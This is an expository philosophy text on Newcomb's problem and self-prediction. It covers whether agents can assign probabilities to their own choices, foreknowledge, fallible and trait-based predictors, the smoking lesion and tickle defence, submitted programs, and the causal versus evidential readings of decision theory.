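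The example shows that these bets don't measure the agent's probability for A, but the agent may still have one. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives another case in which a bet changes the probability it was supposed to reveal. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

Rabinowicz also suggests a bet that would avoid the problem. The agent agrees on a price and a prize, then lets the other party decide who buys the bet and who sells it. Since the agent doesn't know which side it will be on, the deal gives it no new motive to do A or to avoid it. If the agent judges the deal by its worst expected payoff, it will accept only when the price divided by the prize equals its probability for A. Rabinowicz admits that such complete uncertainty would be hard to arrange in practice.

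Levi also argues that an agent that assigns probabilities to its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. It would then rule out every irrational option in advance, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing left to forbid. Hájek replies that a rational agent can doubt its own rationality. Even an agent that is certain of choosing rationally may still need to work out which option is rational. Slepnev's 2010 agent, for example, has to finish its proof search before it knows which action to take.

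The strong thesis also rules out probabilities for much more than the agent's own options. In one of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he assigned to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so the thesis would forbid it. For the same reason, an agent that believes the predictor is perfect could not assign a probability to the opaque box being full.

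Spohn's simplest argument is that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own choices, because it picks the option it likes best, however probable that option is. Rabinowicz answers that useless probabilities can still be harmless, and that an agent could use them to save time by thinking less about options it is unlikely to choose.

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, likewise objects that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. He argues that being able to form beliefs about one's own acts while deliberating is essential to human agency and freedom, but he doesn't think these beliefs help to justify the acts. His position is therefore compatible with Gaifman's claim that a self-prediction isn't a reason, but not with the claim that a deliberating agent can't predict its own choice.

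Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of this dispute is about words such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction", and that Joyce and his opponents largely agree. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the original idea as a limit on what evidence an agent may rationally consider, whereas Hájek treats it as a ban on having probabilities. His objections to the ban are strong, but most of them do not refute the limit on evidence.

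### Deciding with foreknowledge

An agent who knows that a prediction is true might seem unable to ignore it. Gallow (2022), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, considers agents with foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. The agents get this knowledge from a seer, who might be a time traveller or have a crystal ball.

You can have either $1 or $100, and a seer tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what you would get from each choice. You might object that taking the $1 was inevitable because you already knew you would do it. Gallow replies that knowing something doesn't make it inevitable. As you formed the intention to take the $100, you would have become increasingly confident that the prophecy was false or that you had misremembered it.

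Gallow makes the same point about staying in bed. Someone who knows he will sleep in might argue that he has no reason to get up, since he will miss his meeting anyway. Gallow rejects this argument because the person knows he will miss the meeting only by knowing that he will sleep in. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also limits the role of self-prediction but opposes a complete ban. It argues that how a fully rational and strong-willed person would behave still matters to someone who expects to fall short.

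A prophecy can also give you evidence about your choice without mentioning it. In another case, the seer tells you that your lungs will blacken, and you are confident that only smoking would cause this. The philosopher Reuben Stern thinks you may as well enjoy smoking, since your lungs will blacken whatever you do. Gallow answers that you know only that they will blacken, not that they will blacken whatever you do, and that if you smoke, your choice causes the damage.

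Other cases are harder for Gaifman, because a standard theory of choice seems to need the predictions he excludes. Gallow defends a version of causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about. In the Pauper's Problem, a poor man must go into battle and can spend his savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90 per cent with armour and 10 per cent without. The seer says he will survive.

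Let p be the man's probability that he will buy the armour. With Gallow's figures, causal decision theory assigns a value of 9 + p to buying it and 11 − 9p to going without. Buying is therefore better if p is above one fifth and worse if p is below it. If the man expects to buy the armour, he thinks it will save his life, but if he expects to go without, he thinks he would survive anyway and that buying it would waste his savings.

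Gallow considers it a defect for the right choice to depend on which choice the man expects to make. Gaifman's principle would forbid the man to use p, but without p he cannot use these formulas to choose, and the principle does not necessarily supply a better calculation.

This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because neither a two-boxer nor a one-boxer needs to predict its own choice. By the dominance argument, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing, however likely the agent thinks it is to one-box. The argument for one-boxing uses only the probability that the opaque box is full given each choice.

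### Perfect predictors and the agent's reasons

Gaifman's principle limits the reasons an agent may use, but not what others can predict. Gaifman says that forecasts of a choice are ordinary statements that turn out true or false. Obeying the principle can even make an agent easier to predict. Anyone who knows that Adam is rational and accepts Gaifman's argument can forecast that he will take both $10 boxes.

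The principle also doesn't explain how contrarian agents defeat predictors. Eve got into trouble by treating Cassandra's forecast as evidence, first about an expert's reliability and then about a loan. A contrarian uses the forecast only to identify which action to avoid, not as evidence. Gaifman excludes forecasts from deliberation only when the agent uses them as forecasts, so a contrarian seems to follow his rule. Even if contrarians did count as irrational under the rule, their programs would still run and defeat the predictor.

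*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) distinguishes the claim that an agent can't assign probabilities to its own options from the claim that nobody can always predict a free agent, even with full information and no randomness in how the agent decides. Neither claim follows from the other. Eve can leave Cassandra's forecast out of her deliberation while a friend who knows her well correctly predicts that she will refuse. A contrarian can defeat its predictor whether or not it has an opinion about what it will do.

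## Does the disagreement survive without self-reference?

One-boxers and two-boxers still disagree without self-reference, for example when the predictor relies on a table of traits and neither the predictor nor the person choosing models the other's reasoning. They agree in a version that keeps the self-reference but lets the person choose before the predictor fills the boxes.

### A fallible predictor is enough

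Contrarian agents rule out a predictor that is right about everyone, but the argument for one-boxing doesn't need one. As before, let p be the probability that the forecast matches the choice. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if

p × 1,000,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − p × 1,000,000, so the condition holds when p × 2,000,000 is more than 1,001,000, or p is above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 50.1 per cent, one-boxing pays $501,000 on average and two-boxing pays $500,000. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes. If the visible box held a tenth as much as a full opaque box, the threshold would be 55 per cent.

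The dominance argument doesn't depend on p, so the two arguments conflict at every accuracy above 50.05 per cent. A predictor could be wrong about every contrarian and still exceed this threshold if contrarians are rare enough.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. *When to take one box, when to take two*, by the statistician Radford Neal, disputes this and discusses an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their next choice from their answers to several dozen earlier questions. One box held 20 points and the other held 250 or nothing. Supposedly, 92 per cent of earlier one-boxers had found the 250 points, compared with 17 per cent of two-boxers. On those figures, one-boxing yields 230 points on average and two-boxing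 62.5. Of the 40 people, 65 per cent took one box and the rest took both.

The program didn't exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and people decided quickly, so the experiment is weak evidence about considered opinions. But the subjects still disagreed about a predictor that supposedly looked only at their past answers.

### Prediction from hidden traits

Neal describes how a predictor could do this for real. It sorts people into groups by ordinary facts such as height, birthplace or brain volume, and finds out how often each group one-boxes. In one of his examples there are two groups:

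| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Members who one-box | 5% | 55% |
| Members forecast to one-box | 13.9%, picked at random | all |

Out of every 100 people, 15 one-box, 4 from group A and 11 from group B. The predictor is right about all 11 and about 13.9 per cent of the 4, so it is right about 77 per cent of one-boxers, the same rate as for two-boxers. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

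These figures apply only to someone who doesn't know which group she is in. If she knows that she is in group B and how the predictor treats that group, she knows that the opaque box is full, so even by the expected-payoff argument she should take both. Neal finds this flaw in a published story about a game-show oracle who asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If the contestant knows that nearly all such students two-box, she can infer before choosing that the box is empty.

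The predictor can avoid self-reference by basing its prediction on traits that people can't inspect in themselves, such as gene variants. One-boxing is then evidence about the agent's group. In the example, the probability of being in group B is 73 per cent for a one-boxer and only 11 per cent for a two-boxer.

People may also suspect that the predictor's record doesn't apply to them, because they have information about themselves that the predictor lacks. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time overall but ignores a trait that 20 per cent of people have. Someone who knows she has this trait should expect the predictor to be right about her only 56 per cent of the time, which is still enough for the two arguments to conflict.

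One circularity remains. To learn how often each group one-boxes, the predictor has to test volunteers who believe that it is already accurate, and their choices may depend on how accurate they think it is. It therefore needs an accuracy figure that stays true when people believe it. Neal expects that such a figure exists, but concedes that this is an empirical question. Someone who blames self-reference for the disagreement could point to this circularity, but it concerns a survey result and doesn't require any participant to reason about a machine that is reasoning about her.

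Neal's "impersonal" version removes even the individual forecast. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would one-box, and nobody's otherwise. Suppose you know that either 80 or 20 per cent of people would one-box, think both equally likely, and consider yourself typical. If you one-box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

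One-boxing therefore has an expected payoff of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. Yet everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. The two calculations certainly still conflict, but one-boxers can't use their usual taunt, "why ain'cha rich?" Neal suspects that some people would still take one box, but nobody has run the experiment.

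### When a gene causes both the act and the disease

Medical versions of the problem have no predictor. Nozick imagined a gene that causes both a terrible disease and a preference for an academic career. The better-known version is the smoking gene discussed earlier, often called the "smoking lesion", where smoking itself does no harm. By the dominance argument, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, because she is better off doing so whether or not she has the gene. The expected-payoff argument seems to count against smoking, because smoking is evidence that she will get cancer.

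The two arguments conflict as they do in Newcomb's problem, but people don't disagree about what to do. Neal knows of nobody who thinks the smoker should give up smoking. This might seem to support the view that self-reference causes the paradox, since the disagreement disappears when there is no predictor.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had a different explanation. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and a person can notice that desire before she decides. Suppose 90 per cent of people who crave cigarettes have the gene, and that among them smokers and abstainers are equally likely to have it. Once she notices the craving, she knows she has a 90 per cent chance of having the gene, and whether she smokes doesn't change that probability. The expected-payoff argument then also favours smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the craving.

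The defence works only if the gene acts through desires or beliefs that the person can recognise. It might instead affect how she makes decisions. In Newcomb's problem, everyone wants money and believes the same rules, so people who choose differently must do so mainly because they reason differently.

Eells thought that a common cause couldn't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that Eells assumes everyone has worked out the right rule, and that the long debate over Newcomb's problem shows they haven't. If they had, they would all choose alike and predicting their choices would be trivial. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that a smoking gene must also affect people who have never heard of the correlation, and so can't work by changing their decision rule. Neal answers with a story in which everyone knows the statistics, knows that smoking is harmless, and wants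 to smoke, so smokers and abstainers can differ only in how they decide. He admits that the story is implausible, though not much more so than the original.

This person has no craving to reveal the gene before she decides, so her decision to smoke is itself evidence that she has it. By the expected-payoff argument she should now abstain, but by the dominance argument she should still smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke but calls this an intuitive judgement that others may not share. He also argues that if she followed the expected-payoff argument, she would pay for a genetic test and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. Ahmed rejects similar reasoning about Newcomb's problem, because an act that was a symptom before the test is no longer one afterwards, so the agent faces two different decisions.

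The tickle defence also fails against a perfect predictor. Suppose an agent is certain that the predictor is never wrong. Then it is certain that the box is full if it one-boxes and empty if it two-boxes. Learning about its own desires can make the agent sure of what it will choose, but it can't remove this correlation as long as both choices remain possible.

Only one of the two arguments about what to do has the agent treat its own choice as evidence. This is a smaller kind of circularity, and someone who blames self-reference for the disagreement might fall back on it. Gaifman's principle restricts reasons of that kind. But the same circularity would arise with any common cause, whether or not a predictor exists.

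### Submitting a program

We can also keep the self-reference and change when the person chooses. Suppose she writes a program and hands it to the predictor, which works out what the program will do and fills the boxes. The program then chooses, and she keeps the money. Her program can be as self-referential as she likes, and might, for example, contain the predictor's code and search for proofs about it.

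If she submits a program that just returns 1, the predictor fills the box and she gets $1,000,000. If her program returns 2, she gets $1,000. Her submission causes the box to be full or empty, so the dominance argument doesn't apply to her choice, and both one-boxers and two-boxers will submit a program that one-boxes. They would agree about other predictors too. For example, both camps would submit a hard-to-analyse two-boxing program to a predictor that fills the box by default.

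Two-boxers deny that this is the same decision, because the programmer chooses before the forecast and Newcomb's agent chooses after it. Neal considers it essential to the problem that the agent has plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking could influence the forecast. A two-boxer can therefore wish to be the kind of agent that one-boxes and still take both boxes once they are filled. *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) mentions a similar puzzle, in which a person earns a large reward for intending to drink a non-lethal toxin. The person receives the money before the time to drink, so drinking the toxin gains them nothing.

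Many one-boxers think the decision is the same without self-reference. Functional decision theory treats the forecast as depending on the agent's decision procedure, so the agent should choose what the program's author would have wanted.

A small change to the story brings the disagreement back. After the predictor fills the boxes, the computer breaks down, and the author has to choose by hand. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree again if the predictor foresaw the breakdown and forecast her own choice. If it forecast only what the program would do, both camps will take both boxes, because her choice is no evidence about the contents.

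Those who blame self-reference for the paradox can reply to the program version that the paradox arises only for someone who has to deliberate inside the circle of self-reference. Here the circle contains only the program and the predictor. The program's author makes the choice from outside it, so they can say it is no surprise that the paradox disappears.

This is a fair reply, because the program version changes two things at once. It takes the chooser out of the circle and also moves her choice to before the forecast. The trait-based predictor separates these changes. There the chooser is outside the circle but chooses after the forecast, and the two camps still disagree. We can also leave her inside, facing a machine that reasons about her, and have the machine fill the boxes only after it watches her choose. Everyone then takes one box. (A critic may object that a machine that can watch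 her has no need to reason about her, so the circle does no work in this case.)

### Two readings of "if I took one box"

If self-reference doesn't cause intelligent people to disagree about Newcomb's problem, something else must. One long-standing explanation is that they understand "if I took one box" differently. In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two kinds of expected payoff, one for each reading.

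On the evidential reading, the agent asks what it should expect on learning that it takes one box. Evidential decision theory ranks actions in this way, which gives the expected-payoff argument. On the causal reading, the agent holds fixed whatever its choice can't affect. Let f be its probability that the opaque box is full. The causal expected payoffs are:

- one-boxing: f × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: f × 1,000,000 + 1,000

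Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever f is. The agent need not know anything about how the predictor works, and neither calculation refers to the predictor's reasoning.

The two readings agree about the action the agent actually takes. Gibbard and Harper assumed that if an agent one-boxes, the outcome it would get by one-boxing is the outcome it actually gets. The readings differ about the other action. On the causal reading, a one-boxer who finds the million would have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, but on the evidential reading it should have expected about $1,000 from doing so.

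As Sobel argued, the causal theory gives the same advice when the predictor is perfect. But then no one ever gets the $1,001,000 that the one-boxer supposedly missed, which makes the causal reading harder to accept, especially for a deterministic program. Two-boxers reply that judging a choice often requires imagining things that don't happen. The diagnosis shows exactly where the two camps disagree but doesn't settle the dispute, because each camp thinks its own reading should guide action.

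### Two incompatible probability models

Wolpert and Benford go further and claim that the two camps are playing different games. They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. Fearful thinks the predictor sets its accuracy, meaning the probability of each forecast given each choice, and that he sets only the probability of his choice. Realist thinks the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and that he sets the probability of his choice independently of the forecast.

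They can't both be right in general. Suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate and an agent one-boxes half the time. The agent then one-boxes 90 per cent of the time when the forecast is one-boxing and 10 per cent of the time when the forecast is two-boxing. The choice therefore depends statistically on the forecast, contrary to Realist's assumption.

To prove this for any accuracy α above one half, let z be the probability of two-boxing. After a forecast of two-boxing, the odds of two-boxing are αz to (1 − α)(1 − z). After a forecast of one-boxing, they are (1 − α)z to α(1 − z). If the choice is independent of the forecast, the two odds must be equal. When z is neither 0 nor 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², which is false for any α above one half.

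Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question isn't properly posed until we specify which game the agent is playing. Since their proof covers every accuracy above one half, they call perfect prediction a "red herring". They add that the order of events doesn't affect the mathematics. If the predictor "predicts" after the choice, Fearful worries it can see what he did, and Realist assumes he can hide his choice completely.

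The proof has an exception when z is 0 or 1. The agent then always makes the same choice, so the choice is independent of the forecast. Agents that always one-box or always two-box therefore fit both models, and these are the choices that people disagree about.

Neal objects that Realist's model leaves out the predictor's skill, which is what makes the problem interesting. A two-boxer only has to believe that the choice doesn't cause the forecast, not that the two are statistically independent. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, smoking and cancer are correlated though neither causes the other. If Neal is right, most two-boxers never made the independence assumption that Wolpert and Benford have refuted.

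### Does the answer depend on the predictor?

Several writers think the problem is incomplete because it doesn't specify how the predictor works. Neal recommends two-boxing if the predictor relies on the person's traits. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor of human choices would have to simulate the person's thoughts. Since she might then be the simulation, her choice might cause the box to be full, so even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

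A rough calculation shows why. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is the simulation or the original, and in either case wants the original to get as much money as possible. One-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the box if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is the original, so on average it is better by $499,500.

Neal sets aside perfect predictors because he doubts that one is possible or that anyone could be certain of having met one. His recommendation for nearly perfect predictors depends on the contested view that a simulated mind would be conscious and on the claim that only simulation can be so accurate. That claim may be true for predicting people, but a theorem prover can predict a program without running it, and such a predictor gives the program no reason to suspect that it is a simulation.

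Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists call one theory better than another without saying how to measure success. He imagines a policymaker who can choose which theory a whole population follows. Moving everyone from causal to evidential decision theory costs each person the visible $1,000, but may raise the probability of a full box by some amount Δ. The change is worthwhile if Δ × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means Δ must be above 0.001.

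This resembles the 50.05 per cent threshold. If the predictor's accuracy is p, a one-boxer's chance of finding a full box is 2p − 1 higher than a two-boxer's, and this difference exceeds 0.001 when p exceeds 0.5005. But the difference is a correlation, whereas Δ measures the effect of changing people's decision theory. A predictor that uses only age and sex might have an excellent record, yet Δ would be zero, because a new decision theory doesn't change anyone's age or sex. If the predictor uses body language or brain activity that the theory affects, Δ could be large.

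On this view, either decision theory can do better against a predictor with a perfect record. Evidential decision theory does better if the forecasts would stay perfect after the policy change, since Δ is then 1. Causal decision theory does better if the forecasts come from fixed traits, since the policy change would then end the perfect record. However, the policymaker acts before the forecast, as the author of a program does, so two-boxers can accept the whole calculation and still deny that it shows what someone standing in front of the boxes should do.

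Weber says the problem leaves out whether the being that fills the boxes might act after the choice. He treats it as a game in which the being first fills the opaque box, the agent then chooses, and the being may get a chance to see the choice and change the contents. Let c be the agent's probability that the being gets this chance. One-boxing raises the expected contents of the opaque box by c × $1,000,000 and gives up $1,000, so an agent that cares only about average winnings should one-box if c is at least 0.001.

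The being in Weber's game knows c and wants its forecast to be correct, so it can work out what the agent will do and predict it perfectly, whether c is high or low. Perfect prediction is compatible with either choice, and the agent's belief about the order of events determines which is better.

Nozick's story rules out any later change to the boxes, so an agent that fully believes the story has c = 0 and takes both. Weber has solved a different problem in that respect. But his threshold suggests one reason people might one-box in practice. After seeing a surprisingly long run of correct forecasts, someone need only assign a one-in-a-thousand probability to the idea that the choice somehow affects the contents.

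### When does the agent decide?

Another diagnosis is that the story places the decision too late. If the predictor can tell what an agent will do, perhaps the agent has already decided, and taking the boxes only carries out that decision. On this view, the agent made the real choice earlier, when it became the sort of agent that takes one box or two. That choice can cause the prediction, so both camps should recommend one-boxing, as they do for the author of a program. Neal attributes a view like this to Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that thinking about the problem merely reveals an opinion the person already had.

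The diagnosis is most plausible for a perfect predictor, since a merely reliable one might only be making a good guess about someone who is still undecided. If the forecast can't be wrong, something must already determine the agent's later action when the predictor examines her. On this view, a person in front of the boxes no longer has a decision to make, and asking which she should take has no more point than asking what a finished program should return.

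Neal objects that people can reconsider their opinions and reach different conclusions. A defender can reply that a perfect predictor would have foreseen the change of mind. But in a deterministic world, events before a person's birth also fix what she will do, so the same reasoning implies that she never makes any decision, including the earlier one that the diagnosis assumes.

Programs suggest a better way to separate the two questions, because an action can be settled in advance and still depend on deliberation that hasn't happened yet. The text of Slepnev and Nesov's agent fixes its action before the world program runs, but the agent compares the payoffs of one-boxing and two-boxing only when it runs, and it one-boxes because of that comparison.
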